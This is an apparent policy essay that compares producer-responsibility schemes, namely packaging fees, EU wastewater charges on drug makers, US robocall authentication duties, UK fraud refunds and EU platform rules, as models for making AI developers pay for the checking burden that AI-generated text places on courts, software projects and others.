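Fee modulation charges producers less for designs that are easy to recycle and more for designs that are not, in an attempt to restore the incentive that collective schemes weaken. France introduced the method in 2010 and strengthened it by law in 2020. By 2025, fifteen of its nineteen EPR schemes used it, according to the *2025 overview of modulation in EPR schemes* (2026) by ADEME, the French environment agency.

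The evidence that modulation changes products is weak. EPRS says only that the effect depends on how high the fees are, how much they differ between designs, and what other rules and market conditions apply. One obvious problem is that the fees are small. If the yoghurt maker's pot were impossible to recycle and the administrator doubled the fee, the company would pay another 0.4p on a product that might sell for £1. It might still redesign the pot to save £40,000 a year, but only if the change was cheap and customers didn't mind the new look.

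EPR has done better at paying for waste treatment. The OECD's *New aspects of EPR* credits it with raising the share of material that countries recover. The campaign group Zero Waste Europe (2026) objects that the schemes favour waste management over reuse and repair, and wants a separate budget for reducing waste. A levy on AI developers would probably follow the same pattern. It could pay for checking soon after it began, but a small levy might never lead a developer to build a model whose output needs less checking.

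### Charging drug makers for cleaner water

Used packaging can be collected, unlike AI output. Swallowed medicine is a closer parallel. *Extended Producer Responsibility in Sweden* (Swedish EPA, 2020) lists pharmaceuticals among the seven product groups covered by producer responsibility, but pharmacies can take back only unused pills. Residues of the medicines people take enter the sewers, along with cosmetics they wash off, and ordinary sewage treatment does not remove either effectively.

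The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3019* (2024) requires a further stage, quaternary treatment, to remove these micropollutants. A fifth of the plants that treat sewage from the equivalent of 150,000 people or more must introduce it by the end of 2033, and all of them by 2045. Smaller places, down to 10,000 people, need it only where the residues put health or the environment at risk. By the end of 2028, member states must make producers of medicines and cosmetics pay at least 80% of the full cost, including construction, operation and monitoring. Governments may finance part of the rest.

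Producers have to act through a collective organisation, and each contributes according to the quantity of its substances and how hazardous they are in wastewater. Producers that put less than one tonne of these substances a year on the EU market are exempt, because the paperwork would be out of proportion to the benefit. Producers also pay nothing for substances they can show are rapidly biodegradable or leave no micropollutants.

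The burden from drug residue arises in a similar way to the burden from AI. Patients use the product lawfully and as intended, the manufacturer does not want the residue, and a public plant has to accept whatever arrives. The directive charges the manufacturer for a countermeasure that someone else operates, without blaming the manufacturer or the patient. A court that receives chatbot-written briefs is in much the same position as the plant. The case for charging AI developers is stronger in one respect, because a developer can often change what its system produces, while a patient can't take a drug without excreting some of it.

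Not every drug maker has that option either. In its June 2026 resolution *Implementation of the Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (UWWTD)*, the European Parliament noted that generic medicines contain the same active ingredient as the original product, so their makers have more difficulty reducing pollution at the source. These makers also face tight price controls and low margins, and they supply nearly 70% of the medicines dispensed in the EU. A small company that sells a chatbot built on another firm's model is in a similar position because it may be unable to add a watermark or retrain the model. Charging the firm that trained the model would place the cost on the party able to change it.

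The one-tonne exemption is convenient but crude, because a few kilograms of a potent hormone can do more harm than tonnes of a milder substance. An exemption for small AI developers would have the same weakness if it covered a start-up whose only product wrote legal complaints in bulk.

### The fight over the bill

The Commission's original assessment put the cost of quaternary treatment at about €1.2 billion a year by 2040, or €1.56 billion in 2025 prices. *Updated estimation of the costs of quaternary wastewater treatment in the EU* (2025), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at €1.48–1.8 billion a year by 2045. Treatment was more expensive per person than the original assessment had assumed, but the final law required less of it. The Commission estimates that if companies passed on the whole cost, each person would pay between €2.64 and €3.20 more a year for medicines by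 2045.

Germany and Spain have reported costs several times higher than the Commission's. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, and assumptions about how many plants need the treatment can change the estimates a great deal. Pistocchi (2022) put advanced treatment everywhere in the EU at about €4 billion a year, against €1.5 billion for a compromise that focused on large plants and places at risk. The *Technical note on the Joint Research Centre report* (2026) from Medicines for Europe, the generic drug makers' association, objects that the new study leaves open whether the scheme is feasible and proportionate for medicines. The objection is fair, because an average of three euros per person is little for most households but doesn't show whether a company with one cheap, polluting drug can go on selling it.

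The more damaging dispute is over who causes the pollution. The Commission attributed about 92% of the micropollutant load to medicines and cosmetics, including 26% to cosmetics. According to Cosmetics Europe's *Advocate General rejects targeting of pharmaceuticals and cosmetics sectors as sole funders* (2026), the true figure for cosmetics is 1–2%. The trade association says the Commission's data included banned substances, an insecticide that cosmetics don't contain, and common dietary fats.

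Producers' 80% of the €1.56 billion annual cost is about €1.25 billion. If the two industries divided that according to the Commission's shares, cosmetics makers would pay roughly €350 million a year. If cosmetics makers instead paid 1.5% of the total cost, they would pay about €23 million.

Companies and trade associations brought sixteen cases against the directive. The EU's General Court dismissed them in February 2026 because the rules apply generally and no claimant could show that the rules concerned it individually, as McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?* explains. Appeals followed, and in May an Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the provisions were valid. Poland had already sued, and as a member state it does not have to show individual concern. It argues that charging only these two industries breaches both the polluter-pays principle and equal treatment,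 according to the notice of its action on EUR-Lex.

On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the 80% rule and the list of products it covers. EFPIA, the association of research-based drug companies, reports that Kokott found serious deficiencies in how the EU institutions had calculated toxicity and no scientifically sound comparison of all the relevant sources. EFPIA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it says its members are committed to paying their fair share, and it objects to how the costs are divided.

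The opinion does not bind the court, which should rule in 2027, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa activa salvaguardas a medicamentos ante la Directiva de Aguas* (2026). Politicians are divided too. In June the Parliament passed a resolution that asked for a new impact assessment and a temporary suspension of the payment rules, but also reaffirmed its support for the existing deadlines. The vote was 294 to 245, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Resolution on the implementation of the Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (UWWTD)*. Environment Commissioner Jessica Roswall rejected calls to stop the clock, EU Reporter reported. But on 25 November the Commission opened a consultation on exemptions that would ease the cost for drug makers, according to Redacción Médica's *Bruselas abre la consulta para fijar la exención de la industria farmacéutica* (2026). As of early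 December 2026, the directive remains in force, and member states have until 31 July 2027 to write it into national law.

Courts may well accept charging a manufacturer for the effects of its customers' ordinary use, even if they strike down this particular scheme. But the main lesson for AI is that a legislature that wanted developers to pay for court staff would need to measure how much extra work AI causes before deciding who owed what.

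### Counting what AI produces

Packaging fees work fairly well because weight is easy to measure and a reasonable guide to cost, since nearly every yoghurt pot becomes waste within weeks of its sale.

Developers can count their output too. A company that runs a model on its own servers records how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, each paying customer uses. But most of this text burdens no one. A fee per word would be fifty times higher for a novelist's 100,000 words of drafts that no outsider sees than for a 2,000-word report of an imaginary software flaw, even though the report takes up several hours of curl's volunteers' time.

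The wastewater directive deals with a milder version of this problem by adjusting fees to how hazardous each product is. Regulators could charge AI developers more for uses that create more checking, but they would have to know what customers were doing with the model. Also, nobody can reliably tell which model wrote an unmarked essay, whereas chemists can test sewage for a particular drug.

The responsible industry as a whole is easier to identify for AI than for micropollutants, because AI-written text comes only from AI systems. Micropollutants also come from sources other than medicines and cosmetics, which is why the Commission's choice of those two industries is so contentious. It is still difficult to separate the burden AI-written text adds from the burden of the careless work people have always sent.

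Statistics can estimate how much of a large body of text language models have altered, even when no one can classify a single document with confidence. Liang and colleagues (2024) compared word use across thousands of peer reviews for AI conferences and estimated that language models might have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Such an estimate could support a charge on developers as a group, but it would not show how to divide the charge among them. It is also only a starting point for measuring the burden, because a review that a chatbot has polished may take no longer to read.

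### Free riders, orphan products and exports

Some producers sell goods without registering or paying, which leaves other producers or taxpayers to cover their share. In its first year, the UK packaging scheme needed £1.523 billion but invoiced only £1.46 billion, because it expected late registrants to make up the difference. Public money helped cover a shortfall in producers' fees. Online sellers in other countries are especially hard to reach. EU rules require producers to appoint an authorised representative in each member state where they sell, but the Commission has proposed suspending this duty until 2035 for companies based in the EU. The European Parliament wants to limit the suspension to small and micro businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back waste exemption for small businesses amid circular economy push* (2026).

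In AI, the free rider would be a chatbot company with no office or assets in the country that imposes the duty. Free riding could do more damage here than in packaging, because shoppers rarely choose a yoghurt for its recycling fee, while someone who sends out hundreds of flaw reports has good reason to choose a service that is cheap and leaves no watermark. Germany requires online marketplaces to refuse sellers who have not registered their packaging. App stores and cloud companies could refuse unregistered AI companies in the same way, but they have no control over a model running on the sender's own computer.

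An orphan product is one whose producer has disappeared or cannot be identified. When the EU introduced its rules for electronic waste, households already owned millions of appliances, some from companies that no longer existed. The law divided the cost of treating them among the producers then on the market. Producers can also set money aside in advance. *Extended Producer Responsibility* (Lidgren and Skogh, 1996) considers guarantee funds alongside liability as parts of such a system.

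Open-weight models can easily become orphans. If the developer goes out of business, copies on other people's machines still work, but there is nobody left to charge. Detection tools can be orphaned too, because once the company that held a watermark's key has closed, editors can't use the watermark to identify the marked pictures still in circulation. Money alone would not solve this, but developers could deposit the key and a working detector with a public body before they release a model.

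Exporting a used product moves the burden of disposal abroad, but not the fee meant to cover it. A German buyer may pay for the recycling of a television that is taken apart in Ghana by people who receive none of the money. The OECD describes a debate about extending producers' responsibility beyond the domestic costs that EPR has traditionally covered.

AI output routinely crosses borders. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to write a flaw report for a volunteer in a third. A national fund would probably pay its own country's courts and schools first, and might have no legal basis for paying that volunteer. But anyone who can reach a public website can use a free tool posted there. A duty to supply tools may therefore help more people than a duty to fund when burdens cross borders.

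## Duties to stop spam, robocalls and scams

Packaging rules make companies pay for their own products, whereas rules against robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated voice) give phone companies duties over messages that other people send. Phone companies resemble AI developers in that most people use their services harmlessly and a few use them to burden strangers. But a phone company bears less responsibility for the messages, because it only carries them, while a chatbot writes them.

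### From punishing senders to regulating carriers

The United States first tried to stop junk messages by regulating senders. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email people without their permission, as long as it doesn't disguise who it is or what the message is about, gives a postal address, and stops within ten business days if the recipient opts out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers can sue senders who break these rules, but ordinary recipients can't. The act doesn't require mail providers to filter messages, though it leaves them free to refuse mail.

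Spammers who ignored the act were hard to catch because they forged their addresses, worked from abroad or sent mail through other people's infected computers. Spam's share of all email rose for several more years. In 2004 the FTC advised Congress against a do-not-email list, partly because spammers could use it to find working addresses. The agency said email first needed a way to authenticate senders.

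Spam filters did far more for recipients. Mail providers had good reason to pay for them, since customers with inboxes full of spam could switch to a competitor. The largest providers eventually became powerful enough to set conditions for senders. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, although no law obliged the two companies to impose this rule.

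Phone companies had less freedom to filter because, as common carriers, they had to connect the calls they received. Until 2017, their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had not clearly allowed them to block certain calls, such as those from unassigned numbers, without asking the customer.

Meanwhile, calling had become very cheap. Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the US cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Wholesale rates are now below one cent a minute, and many providers bill in six-second steps. One loan campaign made well over 30 million calls in June 2026, according to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), a press release from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. At one cent a minute, 30 million six-second calls would cost $30,000.

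Fines did little to change this calculation. In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the main robocall statute. The FCC lists ten penalty orders that it has referred to the Department of Justice since 2018 because the offenders hadn't paid.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer had voters called with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice that encouraged them not to vote. The recording cost $150. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September and referred the order to the Justice Department in December. It also pursued Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. Ignoring the FCC was easier for Kramer than it would be for a phone company that wants to stay in business.

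### How the TRACED Act works

Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, when anyone with the right software could spoof a call, making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. The act required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for authenticating caller ID.

When a customer makes a call, the customer's phone company attaches a digital signature that identifies the company and the calling number. It also adds one of three grades, known as attestation levels:

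- **A**: the company knows the customer and vouches for their right to use the number.
- **B**: the company knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- **C**: the company knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. Large phone companies had to start signing calls by 30 June 2021, and smaller ones followed.

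An A grade doesn't mean that the caller is honest. A swindler who rents a number in the ordinary way is entitled to use it, so the call can correctly receive an A. The grade can also be wrong, as it was when Lingo gave an A to the fake Biden calls. The number on voters' screens belonged to a New Hampshire political operative who had nothing to do with Kramer.

The industry also has to decide which companies may sign calls. A governance body, STI-GA, sets the conditions. A company that meets them receives a token, which it exchanges for a signing certificate. More than 1,900 providers took part in 2025, according to the body's own report (STI-GA, 2026).

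Phone companies may not bill customers separately for signing calls. The TRACED Act required this ban, according to an FCC fact sheet (2020), and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Line item charges* (2020) applies it to households and small businesses. The companies can still recover the cost through their general prices, so customers may be paying for signing without knowing it. But they can't sell protection against spoofing as an optional extra that poorer customers go without.

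The FCC's strongest power over carriers comes from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every phone company has to file a certification there and describe what it does to stop illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removal cuts a company off from the US network. The FCC can remove a company without finding its equipment or collecting any money from it.

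In August 2025 the FCC used this power to remove 185 companies. According to the FCC (2025), they had kept deficient certifications after repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators. Less than three weeks later it removed over 1,200 more, and other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls. TransNexus calculated in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) that the two rounds covered about 13.7% of the certifications on file. However, the FCC removed the second group for inaccurate filings, so the total is not a count of robocallers.

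To find the source of a suspicious call, investigators have to trace it back through every company that handled it, because each one knows only which company passed it the call. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company. Now the Industry Traceback Group, which phone companies run and pay for, asks the recipient's company where the call came from, then asks the company it names, and continues until it reaches the caller's provider or a dead end. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer within 24 hours.

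The group started 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, according to the FCC. In 69% of completed tracebacks, the caller's provider warned the caller or ended the service, down from 84% in 2023. The group also encountered 275 providers for the first time. Starting an internet phone company takes little more than rented servers and a virtual office, so someone whose company is removed from the database can try again under another name.

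### What the duties have achieved

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, based on data from hundreds of phone companies that buy the firm's software. This is the highest share it has recorded, though it comes five years after the deadline for large companies. Calls with an A grade made up 33.8% of the total, up from 25.2% ten months earlier in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

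Many calls lose their signatures on the way, because signing works only on internet-based networks and older equipment strips the signature out. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. If the first company signed every call and each handover to another company preserved the signature 85% of the time, a call that went through four handovers would arrive signed only 52% of the time (0.85⁴).

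Among the seven largest US carriers, about 85% of the traffic exchanged with other carriers is signed, but for smaller carriers the figure is around 20%, according to TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services. Replacing old equipment is expensive, and Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers have told the FCC they shouldn't pay a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit. The FCC has proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another form of authentication. TransNexus suspects that certain companies deliberately route calls over old links, which drop the signatures, to hide that they signed them.

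The grades help somewhat to identify robocalls. TransNexus found that in August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. But a company that earns money from each call has a reason to grade generously, and the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A.

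The total number of robocalls hasn't changed much. YouMail's index put it at 58.5 billion in 2019 and about 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. It then stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Critics noticed early that signing had not reduced the total. Commsrisk's *November Statistics Confirm Upward Trend for US Robocalls* reported 4.75 billion calls in one month, more than in any earlier month since signing became mandatory. In the twelve months to June 2026, the total fell to 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022.

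YouMail's robocall totals are a poor measure of the burden, because the company extrapolates them from its own users and includes calls that people want. In June 2026, 53% of robocalls were notifications and payment reminders, and 47%, or about 2 billion calls, were telemarketing and scams.

Complaints have fallen further. The FTC received about 48% fewer reports of unwanted calls in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021, although the number rose in the last of those years. At the FCC, the decline was largest for misleading caller ID, the problem that signing addresses:

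| Complaints to the FCC | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading caller ID | 53,763 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −46% |
| Sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call list | 92,043 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −21% |
| Automated or recorded calls and unsolicited faxes | 38,657 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −14% |

Between 2023 and 2024, complaints about misleading caller ID kept falling while the other two kinds rose. This is the best evidence that signing calls has reduced spoofing, but it isn't conclusive. One complaint can count in several rows, and people who have stopped answering unknown numbers have less reason to complain. Blocking apps and the carriers' own filters have also improved. Complaints to the FTC about illegal robocalls peaked in fiscal 2017, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), about four years before large companies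 had to sign calls.

Some robocallers probably changed carriers. The seven largest carriers originated 8% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2022 and 2% a year later, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN gap* (2023). Total volume did not fall to match, which one would expect if callers driven off the large networks moved to smaller ones that accepted them.

The FCC was slow to measure whether caller ID authentication helped the people who get the calls. Its 2022 review assessed how well the technology authenticated caller ID. In 2025 the agency asked whether it should also consider the effect on spoofing and illegal robocalls, according to Mintz's *Telephone and texting compliance news* (2025). A regulator that required AI developers to supply checking tools could make the same mistake if it counted how many developers had a tool but didn't measure whether teachers or editors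 spent less time checking.

The FCC has recently focused on the companies that let illegal calls in. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from May, cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls. The database then held 10,872 companies. The proposal would require each company to investigate any company whose calls it accepts, including that company's owners, real address and any recent regulatory action against it. Companies would also have to refuse unsigned calls that reach them over the internet. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

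EPIC, a privacy group, doubts that stricter versions of the same rules will work. It told the FCC that Americans still receive more than a billion scam calls a month and that "doing more of the same" seems unlikely to change this. It wants the FCC to add a market-based approach.

### Making companies repay scam victims

The TRACED Act gives people who answer scam calls no right to a refund from the phone company. Some countries have made companies pay for victims' losses.

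Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending them a bank transfer. The sending firm and the receiving firm each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. If someone sees an advertisement for a fake investment on a social network and transfers £10,000, each bank pays about £5,000. The social network pays nothing, although the industry association UK Finance traces around 70% of these transfer frauds to online sources.

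Under the earlier voluntary code, the sending bank usually paid most of the refund. The two banks now split it evenly, which gives the receiving bank a reason to check who is opening accounts. The receiving bank is often better placed to catch the fraudster, who has to use one of its accounts to collect the money.

Victims have clearly gained. In the first three months they recovered 86% of the money lost in cases the rule covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule. That compares with roughly two thirds in 2023, though the 2023 figure covers a slightly different set of cases. The effect on fraud itself is less certain. UK Finance counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. Opponents had warned, as Baumol and Oates did about pollution, that full compensation would make people careless. The fall in cases is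 weak evidence against that, since carelessness would tend to raise the number.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. Under the framework, victims can claim compensation only from companies that failed in these duties, and several companies may share liability. An investor deceived by a scam advertisement on a social network might therefore recover money from the network, but only if it had done too little about such advertisements. Australians' reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before the framework became law, so the fall can't be attributed to it.

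EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The bank could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rules include a long transition period and have no measurable results yet.

In cases of deliberate abuse, the EU approach would be more appropriate for AI developers than the British one. A developer can't know in advance which customers will send out worthless reports of software flaws, but if a software project identifies the account responsible, continuing to serve it is the developer's choice.

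### How far the telephone rules fit AI

Call signing has had limited success partly because a robocaller needs only one careless carrier. Watermarks, another form of authentication, would be similarly weak if only some AI developers used them. If every phone company signed its calls, people could treat an unsigned call as suspicious, but an unmarked essay wouldn't be suspicious in itself even if every developer used watermarks, because people also write essays themselves.

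The FCC can also have a carrier's calls blocked if it refuses to cooperate, because those calls have to pass through other companies to reach anyone. Regulators can't block text from an open-weight model this way, because someone can email it to a court and the mail provider can't reliably tell it from a letter the sender typed.

Mail providers and phone companies avoid part of this difficulty by checking who is sending a message rather than how it was produced. A software project could likewise accept flaw reports only from people with an established account, whichever model they used. The project would lose some useful reports from newcomers, and it would still have to do the screening itself.

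A developer most resembles a carrier when its AI agent fills in forms or sends emails from the developer's own servers, because the developer then knows which customer gave the instructions and can suspend the account. A rule modelled on traceback could require the developer to investigate within 24 hours when a court or police force reports a problem. A similar rule might help Ryabitsev if it made the services that disguise crawlers' traffic by routing it through millions of home connections disclose which customer sent the requests. But no chain of companies records where an essay goes after a student copies it out of a chat window.

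Splitting the cost as British banks do would be even harder. A fraudulent transfer is for an exact amount and both banks have records of it, but a court usually can't tell which developer's system invented a case.

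## Safety duties of online platforms

Online platforms store their users' posts and can delete them, whereas phone companies pass calls on without keeping a copy. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024, builds on this difference. It gives people affected by a post several ways to get the post removed, some of which platforms pay for.

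### From a report to a ruling

Suppose a doctor finds an advertisement on a social network in which an AI imitation of her recommends a diet pill. The DSA requires the network to offer an easy way to report the advertisement, decide promptly on her report and tell her the outcome. This procedure, called notice and action, puts pressure on the network because after a precise notice it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the illegal post, which is its best legal defence. The network pays the staff who review the report. Reporting is free, but the doctor has to find the advertisement and explain what is wrong with it, and do both again when the scammer posts another copy.

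If the network leaves the advertisement up, she has at least six months to complain. Complaining is free, and the network can't use software alone to decide her complaint. She can also take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, which a national regulator has certified as independent. Small platforms are exempt from the rules on complaints and disputes, but they must still follow those on notice and action.

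Under Article 21, in the text published by the Council of the EU, if the dispute body sides with the doctor, the network pays all of the body's fees and refunds her reasonable expenses. If the network wins, she doesn't have to reimburse it unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body can charge her a nominal fee at most, and it can't charge the network more than the body's own costs.

When Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body in Dublin, opened in 2024, it charged the platform €95 and the user €5 for each case, and refunded the user's €5 if the user won. The platform paid at least 95% of the fees even when its decision had been right. If a careful internal review costs €10, a €95 charge gives the platform some reason to do one.

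However, the rulings aren't binding, so the network could pay the €95 and still leave the advertisement up. Platforms also have reason to worry about bias, because users choose the dispute body, and a body that charges for each case could attract business by siding with users. The DSA limits this risk by forbidding dispute bodies to link their members' pay to the outcome. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. People mostly appeal when they think they can win, so this figure isn't evidence that the bodies are biased or that half of all moderation decisions are wrong.

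### Trusted flaggers

Some organisations routinely report illegal posts to platforms. A national regulator can name such an organisation a trusted flagger if it is expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. Platforms must then deal with its notices first, because they should be more accurate than an average user's, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. There are more than 70 trusted flaggers, including the Bank of Ireland and the Belgian child-protection charity Child Focus, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

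The DSA gives trusted flaggers priority but no payment. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven of them for *There is literally zero funding*, whose title sums up their complaint. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, described certification as lengthy and burdensome. Once certified, a flagger has to publish a detailed report on its notices every year. If a platform complains that many of the notices are inaccurate, the regulator can investigate and suspend the flagger's status during the investigation.

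Priority doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, says some platforms responded to its notices late, inadequately or not at all. Heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that vzbv staff have also complained to the regulator about Google, which invented the trusted flagger system.

Platforms reply that they already spend heavily on safety. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and TikTok's chief executive said his company expected to spend more than $2 billion on safety that year. The platforms also have to check every notice themselves, because a flagger can't order them to delete anything. And they can argue that paying flaggers would compromise the independence the DSA requires.

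The argument about independence is weak. The DSA also requires dispute bodies to be independent, including financially, yet it lets them charge platforms. A regulator could collect money from all large platforms and pay flaggers a fixed amount for each accurate notice. The argument about spending is better, since platforms clearly do most of the reviewing, but it doesn't help a charity that can't afford to keep searching. A bank may save money on refunds by reporting fraudulent advertisements, but a charity saves nothing by reporting hate speech. If nobody pays for the work, flaggers with a commercial interest in it will tend to be the ones that continue.

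### Reducing risks in advance

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from how people use them, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. They pay for a yearly independent audit as well. To protect people like the doctor, a network might verify who its advertisers are or label deepfakes, which the DSA lists among the possible measures. California's AI law also gives large platforms some duties.

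This responsibility is broader than a phone company's, and it applies without proof that the platform did anything wrong. But the platform chooses the measures, subject to supervision, and can comply without giving anything to the people who deal with the consequences. It must assess risks that include illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. These risks don't expressly include the time other institutions spend checking what users send them. A similar duty for AI developers would help courts and schools only if the law named that burden.

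### Fees that pay for supervision

The largest platforms also pay the European Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The fee covers the Commission's estimated costs, and each platform's share depends on its number of users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the year before. Meta made about $39 billion in profit in 2023, which would cap its 2024 fee at roughly $20 million. It expected to pay €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

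Under a cap based on profit, a company with no profit pays nothing. If lawmakers copied this cap for AI, a developer losing money would be exempt no matter how many people used its chatbot.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to each decision. Because the method was essential to the fee, it belonged in a delegated act, a more general kind of EU legislation. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, and it kept the decisions in effect for up to a year after the rulings became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. This defect was much smaller than the one the Advocate General found in the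 wastewater directive, where the dispute is over whether the right industries are paying.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, companies pay fees to the regulator, Ofcom, if the relevant parts of their services earn at least £250 million a year worldwide. Companies with less than £10 million in revenue from UK users are exempt. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that every payer is charged the same percentage of its revenue, calculated by dividing Ofcom's total cost by the payers' combined revenue. If the cost were £50 million and the combined revenue £200 billion, the rate would be 0.025%, and a company at the threshold would owe £62,500. Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* gives Ofcom's planning figure as 0.02–0.03%. More than 40 companies submitted notifications for the first year, and Ofcom sent invoices in October 2026.

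Meta is contesting this formula as well. At a High Court hearing that month, its lawyer said the use of worldwide revenue could lead to "companies such as Meta bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). Meta wants the calculation to reflect its UK business. Ofcom replied that it had struck a careful balance.

Neither fee pays the people who report harmful posts or suffer from them. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, a letter to Ofcom, the UK's technology secretary says that the companies should cover the costs of regulation (Kendall, 2025). Part 6 of the act, *Duties of providers of regulated services*, requires Ofcom to carry any surplus into the next year's calculation. Ofcom therefore can't give the money to a charity that helps victims, whereas a gambling levy can pay for addiction treatment.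 An AI law could copy either fee in full without reducing the amount of checking a court has to do.

### Tools that companies gave away

Platforms and software companies have sometimes supplied tools to outsiders. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find copies of known child abuse images. The software converts a picture to black and white, resizes it, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each square. The resulting numbers, called a hash, stay nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. A platform compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes from known abuse images. Nobody can reconstruct a picture by looking at its hash, so organisations can share the list without sharing the pictures.

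Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US charity that maintains one of the main lists. Microsoft also licenses the technology free of charge to companies and police forces it has vetted. It doesn't publish the full method, because that would help people alter images to avoid a match. Each platform runs the comparison on its own uploads or uses Microsoft's free online service.

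Farid has put the rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a platform that checked five billion images a day would get one about every ten days. Such an error can be serious for the person involved, because US law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material, and a report can lead to a police investigation. Software that looks for abuse images not yet on any list has to classify pictures by what they show, and it makes different mistakes. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account, *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

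Companies have since applied hashing to other content. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of hashes from terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a non-profit funded by its members, now runs it. When one member adds a hash, the others can find copies on their own services, and each decides whether to delete them. Access is limited mainly to member companies. Human rights groups object that outsiders can't inspect the database, so if one company wrongly classes a video of a war crime as propaganda, several platforms may remove the evidence.

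StopNCII.org lets adults who are worried about someone sharing their intimate images submit hashes of those images to participating platforms. The British charity SWGfL launched it in 2021 with Meta's support. A woman selects the picture on her phone, which computes the hash, and only the hash is shared. She doesn't have to search each platform or send the picture to a stranger. Because SWGfL never sees the image, someone could submit an ordinary photograph, so platforms need to check a match before removing it.

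YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007 to help copyright owners find their work in uploaded videos. A record company uploads a song, YouTube turns it into a digital fingerprint, and the system checks every new video against the fingerprint. The owner can block a matching video, track its audience or collect its advertising revenue. YouTube said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system.

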